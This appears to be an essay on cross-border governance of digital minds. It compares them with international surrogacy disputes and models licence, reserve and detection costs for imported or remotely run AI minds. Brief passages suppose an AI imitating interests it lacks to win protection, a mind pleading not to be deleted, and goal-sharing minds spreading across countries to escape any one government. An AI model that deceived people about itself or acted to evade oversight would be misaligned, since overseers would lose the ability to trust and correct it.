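Some creators may also discourage others from raising the question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that developers could train AI systems to prefer servitude, or to deny being sentient whether or not they are. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* predicts a milder deception, in which companies adjust the interface so that a mind seems happy to customers without being any happier. Protective laws could make this worse. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* warns that if a law applies only to systems that show certain signs of a mind, a developer can remove the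 signs and leave the mind as it was.

Judges gave surrogate children legal parents, and officials gave them visas, because determined adults kept asking. A digital mind may have no one asking for it, so the relief that the surrogacy record seems to predict may not come. A closer precedent may be the boy whose Australian parents wanted only his twin sister and never applied for his citizenship.

Other people might sue on a digital mind's behalf, as the child-welfare group Satya did over Manji, but a court would have to accept that they had standing. Digital minds might also speak for themselves, and most of Caviola and Saad's participants expected a sizable number to claim consistently that they have experiences or deserve legal protection. But something that is not a legal person usually cannot file a lawsuit.

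Brain emulations could be an exception. If a firm in another country were running an emulation of a dead woman, her husband might fight for it as hard as Ikufumi fought for Manji. But such cases may come late, since the specialists' median estimates were a 50% chance that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and a 15% chance that it would be a brain simulation.

### Copies and pregnancies

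The number of surrogate births is limited because each one takes a woman about nine months. Caviola and Saad asked how fast digital minds would multiply if the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimates implied that within five years the digital minds' combined capacity for welfare could equal that of a billion people. That is a guess, but even a thousandth of that figure would far exceed the few thousand surrogate pregnancies that foreigners started in the United States in 2020.

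Bostrom and Shulman argue that the "rapid, cheap, and potentially industrial" reproduction of digital minds needs regulation for the minds' own sake. Parents' instincts and sympathies give children some protection, but a profit-seeking firm or a government may have no such feelings about the minds it makes. It might then create minds that would not have good lives because of how it treats or designs them. Asking for the minds' consent may not solve this, because a firm that finds one unusually compliant mind can copy it into what Bostrom and Shulman call an "enormous exploited underclass", every member of which agrees to the work.

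Copying makes displacement more likely, because one country with enough computers could supply customers everywhere. It also makes case-by-case relief less likely. Sir Andrew McFarlane could hear evidence about two particular children in *Re Z*, but no family court could do that for a million instances of a digital mind. A ruling on one instance might cover all its copies, which would help if their circumstances were the same, but identical copies can end up in very different jobs. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* points out that copying minds may take few resources even if protecting them takes many, so a government might not be able to provide the protection it grants.

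Receiving countries would also have a new reason to refuse recognition. Recognizing a baby born in Kyiv would not change the outcome of a British election, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if every instance of a digital mind had a vote, most political power would go to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. Governments could avoid this by protecting digital minds from harm without giving them votes, but some might refuse both for fear that protection would lead to votes.

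The French government's objection that recognition rewards evasion is also stronger for digital minds. A couple whose twins France recognised was unlikely to return with many more children, but a creator whose digital minds were recognised might bring in a thousand more. Bostrom and Shulman accept that, to discourage illegal mass replication, the law might limit the political power of the resulting copies, even if they mattered morally as much as other minds.

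### Customers abroad, minds at home

A British couple with twins in Ukraine had to bring them home eventually, which is why Mr Justice Hedley saw the border as more or less the last chance to enforce British policy. A digital mind's creator may never need to move it across a border, because a mind on a server in one country can answer questions, write software or keep someone company in another.

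The Getty case shows the legal difference this can make. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability's weights entered Britain only in the downloadable version. The web version ran on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe even if Getty won its appeal on importation. Stability could then lose in court over the downloadable version and keep offering the web version.

Remote access therefore makes displacement more likely and makes it less likely that minds will arrive with a disputed status. Many would stay in the permissive country, under its law, and the customers' country would deal only with the customers. India's 2012 rule that the couple's own country must promise to admit the child would serve no purpose for a mind that never leaves. A country can still regulate the sale, but if it bans the service, the mind may work for customers somewhere else.

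Moving a digital mind's work between countries may also protect its creator from any single government. Bostrom and Shulman expect that organisations whose members share the same goals could spread across several countries and survive action by one of them. Surrogacy agencies also spread across several countries, but each pregnancy was carried by one woman in one place, where the police could find her.

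### Stopping the clock

Delay is hard on a child, and judges in the surrogacy cases knew that the children were growing up while they deliberated. This was a large part of the pressure to relent.

A court could order an operator to save a digital mind's current state and stop running it. Refusing to decide would then not obviously harm the mind in the meantime, which would weaken the argument that courts must accept an accomplished fact. This makes case-by-case relief less likely. It may also make a treaty less likely, since a paused mind, unlike a stateless child, would not be growing up during the negotiations.

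A long pause is less clearly harmless. Bostrom and Shulman compare resuming an emulated human to waking someone from a coma, and they think a move between computers can satisfy a mind's interest in survival. But somebody has to restart the mind, and a creator with no customers for it has little reason to. A pause that never ends could be much the same as death for the mind, while letting the receiving country claim that it had decided nothing.

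Pausing digital minds could also make a sudden ban on running them less cruel than a surrogacy ban that catches women mid-pregnancy. A government could order firms to store the minds instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers keep enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget on this may be reasonable. A storage rule would remove one objection to closing at short notice, so it slightly strengthens the prediction that countries will close after a scandal. Whoever kept the stored minds would still have to decide what to do with them.

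### Whether there is anyone to protect

No judge in the surrogacy cases doubted that the child was a person with interests. The whole argument for recognising her parents rested on the harm she would suffer if they weren't recognised. In a case about a digital mind, a judge would first have to decide whether it had interests that could be harmed.

Experts may not help a judge much. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, current AI systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy them in some non-obvious way. Rost describes two serious analyses that both applied global workspace theory to current systems and reached opposite conclusions. Under this theory, a mind is conscious when its specialised parts share information through a common workspace. A judge who heard both could reasonably conclude that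 the creator's opponents had not proved their case.

This uncertainty is also one reason to expect that courts won't grant digital minds the case-by-case relief they gave children born through surrogacy. Hedley could set aside his dislike of the payments because he was sure that refusing a parental order would hurt the twins. A judge who isn't sure that a digital mind can be hurt has much less reason to set aside the creator's property rights. She could also make the opposite mistake, since a system with no interests might imitate them to gain protection.

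Legislators could act without settling the question. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* proposes giving AI a form of legal personhood as a practical tool under uncertainty, and notes that nobody thinks the rivers with legal personhood are conscious. But legislators would have to pass such a law first, whereas X and Y got legal parents under a statute that existed before they were born.

The uncertainty would also affect how the public responds to scandals. Thailand closed to foreign surrogacy clients after the scandal over Gammy, whom anyone could recognise as a baby in need. Caviola and Saad's participants broadly expected the public to underestimate how much welfare digital minds can have. A picture of a server rack is unlikely to move many people, though a recording of a mind begging not to be deleted might. A scandal about harm to humans seems more likely to make a permissive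 country close than one about harm to digital minds, and legislators would then write the new law to protect humans.

Money may also make closure less likely. Inference Magazine reports that Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on companies that register there, which gives the state a strong reason to keep them. A small country that came to depend on revenue from digital minds would have a harder time expelling them than Thailand had expelling surrogacy agencies.

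### Five predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the surrogacy record, adjusted for these differences. They apply to a world where people have created digital minds and at least one large country restricts how people create or treat them.

| Prediction | Evidence from surrogacy | What differs for digital minds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Displacement:** restrictions move creation or use to other countries | Clients went from India to Thailand, and agencies moved on to Nepal, Cambodia and Laos | Copies and remote access move easily, but training needs scarce chips | High for running copies, low to moderate for training leading models |
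| **Disputed status:** countries disagree about a mind's legal position | Britain and Ukraine each assigned X and Y to the other country's couple | At first, most countries may agree that the mind has no status | High that status will be absent in many countries, moderate that two countries will openly conflict |
| **Case-by-case relief:** courts or officials rescue particular minds | Courts found parents for X and Y and the *Re Z* children, and officials gave Manji and the Balaz twins visas | The creator may not want recognition, the mind may not count as a person, and a court can order a pause | Low, except perhaps for brain emulations |
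| **Closure after scandal:** a permissive country shuts suddenly | Thailand closed after the Gammy story | The public may not see a victim, and the host country may earn more | Moderate, and likelier after harm to humans |
| **Stalled treaties:** governments fail to agree on common rules | The Hague project has been dormant since March 2026, after sixteen years | Fewer countries matter, but they may not agree that there is anyone to protect | Fairly high for a treaty on the minds' welfare, lower for one on dangerous AI |

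## A worked case: a thousand minds made in one country and brought to another

Whether creators go abroad will depend partly on how much they save, which this section illustrates with numbers from an invented case. No country has a law like the one described here.

The receiving country requires a licence for each new digital mind, and the creator must set aside $100,000 for the mind's upkeep. The permissive country requires neither. A creator makes 1,000 minds in the permissive country to do accounting work, then moves them to the receiving country for $2,000 each. For simplicity, this example assumes that the licence is free, that making a mind costs the same in both countries, and that the creator never gets the $100,000 back. Making the minds in the receiving country would have cost the creator $100 million in reserves. Moving them costs $2 million, so the creator saves $98 million, or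 $98,000 per mind.

The closest thing to such a law is a set of suggestions in the blog essay *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*. A developer would need a licence before releasing a system that is likely enough to matter morally, and might have to show that it would preserve the system's weights and interview the system about its welfare. The essay also suggests a tax that rises with the probability that the system matters, and compulsory insurance against claims of mistreatment. It concedes that none of these measures is politically acceptable yet. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) mentions a different tax, proportional to the uncertainty about a system's moral status. For a system that almost certainly matters, the first tax would be high and the second close to zero.

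### Four ways to treat the arrivals

| Rule in the receiving country | What happens to the minds | What the creator gains | Closest surrogacy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat them as ordinary software | They get no reserve and no protection | $98 million | France let the Mennesson twins live there but ignored their American parentage |
| Refuse them entry | They stay under the permissive country's law | Nothing from this market, if officials stop them all | Germany refused for two years to admit the Balaz twins |
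| Recognise their foreign status and the creator's rights | They stay the creator's property | $98 million and secure ownership | Germany's Federal Court accepted a Californian judgment naming two men as parents |
| Protect them and charge the creator | They get the reserve and protection they would have had if made locally | $98 million, less any charges | An Australian judge referred a couple to prosecutors, who did not act |

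Treating the minds as software is the easiest rule to administer, because officials don't have to do anything. It also defeats the licence law, since a firm that makes 1,000 minds at home pays $98 million more than a competitor that makes them abroad and brings them in. A creator that wants no duties towards its minds benefits when a country ignores their status, unlike the Mennessons, who wanted France to recognise them as their children's parents.

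Refusing entry works badly when the creator keeps a copy of the weights abroad and can send them again. If officials catch one attempt in ten and only turn the mind back, the creator needs about 1.1 attempts per mind, which raises its average moving cost from $2,000 to about $2,222. If refusal does work, the minds remain in a country with no rules on how to treat them, and the creator may switch them off because it can no longer reach the customers it made them for.

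Recognition here has the opposite effect to recognition in the surrogacy cases. When the German court accepted the Californian judgment, the child gained two people with duties towards it. A court that accepts a foreign title of ownership gives the mind an owner with rights over it, and the creator could ask the police to return a mind that somebody had rescued. Lord Mansfield refused to enforce that kind of right over James Somerset. The mind has no other foreign status to rely on, because the permissive country treats it only as property.

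The fourth rule follows the argument from accomplished fact, but a creator and its minds are easier to separate than parents and the child they are raising. The receiving country can put the first $100,000 of any charge into the reserve the mind should have had, and can appoint someone else to look after the mind if the creator is unfit or bankrupt. Bostrom and Shulman give another reason to penalize creators. Minds designed to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would not fear punishment, so a government might have to punish whoever made them.

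Of the four rules, this one is best for the minds that officials find. Whether it discourages creators from bringing in more depends on how often officials find them and how much they charge the creators.

### How large the charge has to be

If officials detect one imported mind in ten, the creator pays, on average, a tenth of the charge for each mind. To make evasion not worthwhile, the charge must exceed $980,000 a mind, which is ten times the $98,000 the creator saved on each. For any other detection rate, the charge must exceed $98,000 divided by the chance of being caught.

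| Chance that officials detect a mind | Charge per mind must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $98,000 |
| 50% | $196,000 |
| 10% | $980,000 |
| 1% | $9.8 million |

Collecting only the unpaid $100,000 would deter the creator only if officials detected more than 98% of imports, though a government might think it fair. If officials detect one import in ten, the creator pays an average of $10,000 a mind and still expects to save $88,000.

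The $980,000 covers everything the creator pays once caught, including any gains it has to return. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for discouraging false reports in supply chains, distinguishes cheats who keep their gains after detection from those who have to return them. A creator that has to return its $98,000 would need to face a further penalty of more than $882,000.

Better detection can substitute for larger penalties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an Indian example in which compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a fine and a damaged reputation would cost it 3.5 billion. A 3% chance of suffering a breach and being punished for it is enough to make compliance worthwhile. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches is what matters, since the fines are already large. That conclusion depends on the loss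 being 35 times the cost of compliance. A receiving country that collected only the unpaid reserve would charge the creator barely more than the creator had saved, so it would need to raise the charge as well as improve detection.

These calculations treat each mind separately, but finding one could lead officials to the rest. If officials have an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each mind, they have just over a 98% chance of finding at least one in a group of 38. If that discovery exposed the whole group, demanding only the unpaid reserves would be enough to deter the creator. Records that link minds from the same source might therefore be a stronger deterrent than a tenfold penalty. The creator could respond by importing the minds in small lots through separate companies. It could also send all 1,000 in one encrypted file, which would leave officials with a single one-in-ten chance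 of finding them.

A creator caught with the whole batch would owe $980 million. If its owners had already taken out their profits and left only $50 million in the company, the government could collect at most $50 million. The expected penalty would then be $5 million, far less than the $98 million saved. Compulsory insurance would help, but a firm that hides its minds is unlikely to insure them.

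### The difficulty of finding a mind at the border

One in ten may be an optimistic guess, because countries have little practice in taxing what arrives electronically. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing the promise, with two lapses, until it expired in March 2026. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, reports that no member ever imposed such a duty, and thinks practical difficulties were probably a bigger reason than the promise. A later meeting did not settle the matter, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

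By May 2026, 23 WTO members had promised not to impose these duties on one another. If the receiving country is one of them, it would probably be safer charging for permission to run a mind, wherever the mind came from, than charging to bring it in.

The minds could also tell officials how they got there, unless the creator had trained them not to, and this would raise the rate of detection. Counting them may be difficult too. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey pointed out that it may be hard to say what counts as a distinct mind when many instances of one program run in parallel. If the creator persuaded a court that its 1,000 minds were one mind in 1,000 sessions, the unpaid reserve would fall from $100 million to $100,000.

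### Minds that work from abroad

The creator could also leave the minds in the permissive country and sell their accounting services over the internet. It would then save the moving costs too, so evasion would be worth the full $100,000 a mind. Because only the finished accounts would cross the border, the creator would never owe a charge on imported minds, however large the charge was.

The United States recently had this problem with computer chips. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced AI chips to third countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on such chips in data centres elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)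 recounts earlier Commerce Department advice that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The department issued its own rule in November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. The rule can also apply to chips already in a data centre if the operator later starts serving such a company.

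The American rule relies on control of the chip supply, which most receiving countries lack. They have three other ways to reach a mind that stays abroad.

**The creator's residence.** The receiving country could demand the $100,000 from any creator based there, wherever it makes its minds. This is an extraterritorial ban with a payment in place of a prison term. It would work on a firm whose owners and managers are unwilling to move. A firm might try to avoid paying by making the minds through a foreign subsidiary, so the law would have to apply to the ultimate parent company, as the American rule does. A creator that was foreign from the start would owe nothing.

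An inspector could do the most for the minds where they run. Bostrom and Shulman think society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Here the hardware is in the permissive country, which has chosen to require nothing. The receiving country would need that country's cooperation, or the kind of control over chips that the United States has.

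The receiving country could require a licence and a reserve from anyone who sells a digital mind's services to its residents, regardless of the creator's nationality or where the servers are. But the creator would comply only if its profit from those customers exceeded the reserve. If the reserve were $100,000 for each mind, and each mind would earn $60,000 in profit from those customers over its working life, the creator would leave the market and the minds would go on working for customers elsewhere.

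A proportionate demand might keep the creator in the receiving country. If customers there used half of each mind's time, the country could ask for half the reserve, $50,000 per mind, and the creator would still profit by staying. Dividing the reserve this way would also prevent ten countries from each demanding $100,000 for the same mind.

For remote use, a rule on market access looks like the most practical choice for a country with many customers. It would be easier to enforce against businesses that buy accounting services and keep records of their purchases than against people who privately pay for an artificial companion. The country could add a residence rule to cover local creators that serve only foreign customers.

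### Losing personhood in transit

In the case so far, the minds had no legal status to lose. Suppose the permissive country still lets anyone create a mind without a licence, but now makes every mind a legal person. The receiving country still demands its $100,000 reserve and recognises no AI as a person. A mind that had savings and an employment contract at home could not enforce its claim to either after the move.

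The two countries could agree about what the mind is like and still disagree about whether it is a person. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues from John Rawls's political philosophy that an AI without feelings could still be a person, if it had the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. If one country adopted that test and the other required sentience, a mind with both capacities but no feelings would be a person in the first country and property in the second.

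This changes how the four rules work:

- If the receiving country treats the minds as software, they lose every right they had.
- If it refuses them entry, they remain persons where they are.
- It can no longer recognise both their foreign status and the creator's ownership, because the permissive country would presumably not let anyone own a person.
- If it protects them and charges the creator, each mind gains a reserve but cannot sue if somebody misspends it.

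Avoiding wages also gives the creator a new reason to move the minds, even if it has to pay the reserve. Suppose each mind earns $30,000 a year in the permissive country but could not claim wages in the receiving country. The creator would then recover the $102,000 cost of the move and the reserve in about three and a half years.

Requiring the minds' consent would help some of them. Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it, and that moving a mind between computers need not be objectionable if the mind agrees. But they warn that a creator can engineer consent or copy one compliant mind a thousand times. They suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind approve or veto changes to it, as one safeguard against harmful changes. The permissive country could adapt this by consulting a version the creator saved before planning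 the move. The check might expose recent tampering, but not a preference the creator trained in from the beginning.

Consent is also hard to withdraw after the move. A human worker who regrets going abroad can usually go home, but a digital mind that has become property may have no legal way to leave or to stop its owner from selling it.

A right to refuse transfer would be more useful if the permissive country enforced it before the mind left, while the mind could still sue. The right would also have to cover copying, or the creator could leave an unwilling mind where it was and send a copy, which would arrive without the status the original still had. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, and a copy that the creator sends abroad against the original's wishes could be in much the same position as a stolen one.

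The permissive country could instead set a condition that doesn't depend on the mind's preferences. It could borrow from India's 2012 visa rules and forbid creators from sending a mind, or a copy of one, to any country that hasn't promised to keep treating it as a person.

A receiving country that rejects AI personhood might still accept a limited version of this promise. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, a blog essay, suggests that a country that allowed digital minds and later went back to preventing them could still protect those that already existed. A receiving country could likewise protect minds that were persons abroad before a fixed date. It would have to identify them individually, because a promise covering every copy of a model would encourage creators to make more copies.

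Without such a promise, these minds would be better off working remotely. They would remain persons in the country where they ran, and the receiving country could still use a market rule to make the creator pay for their upkeep.
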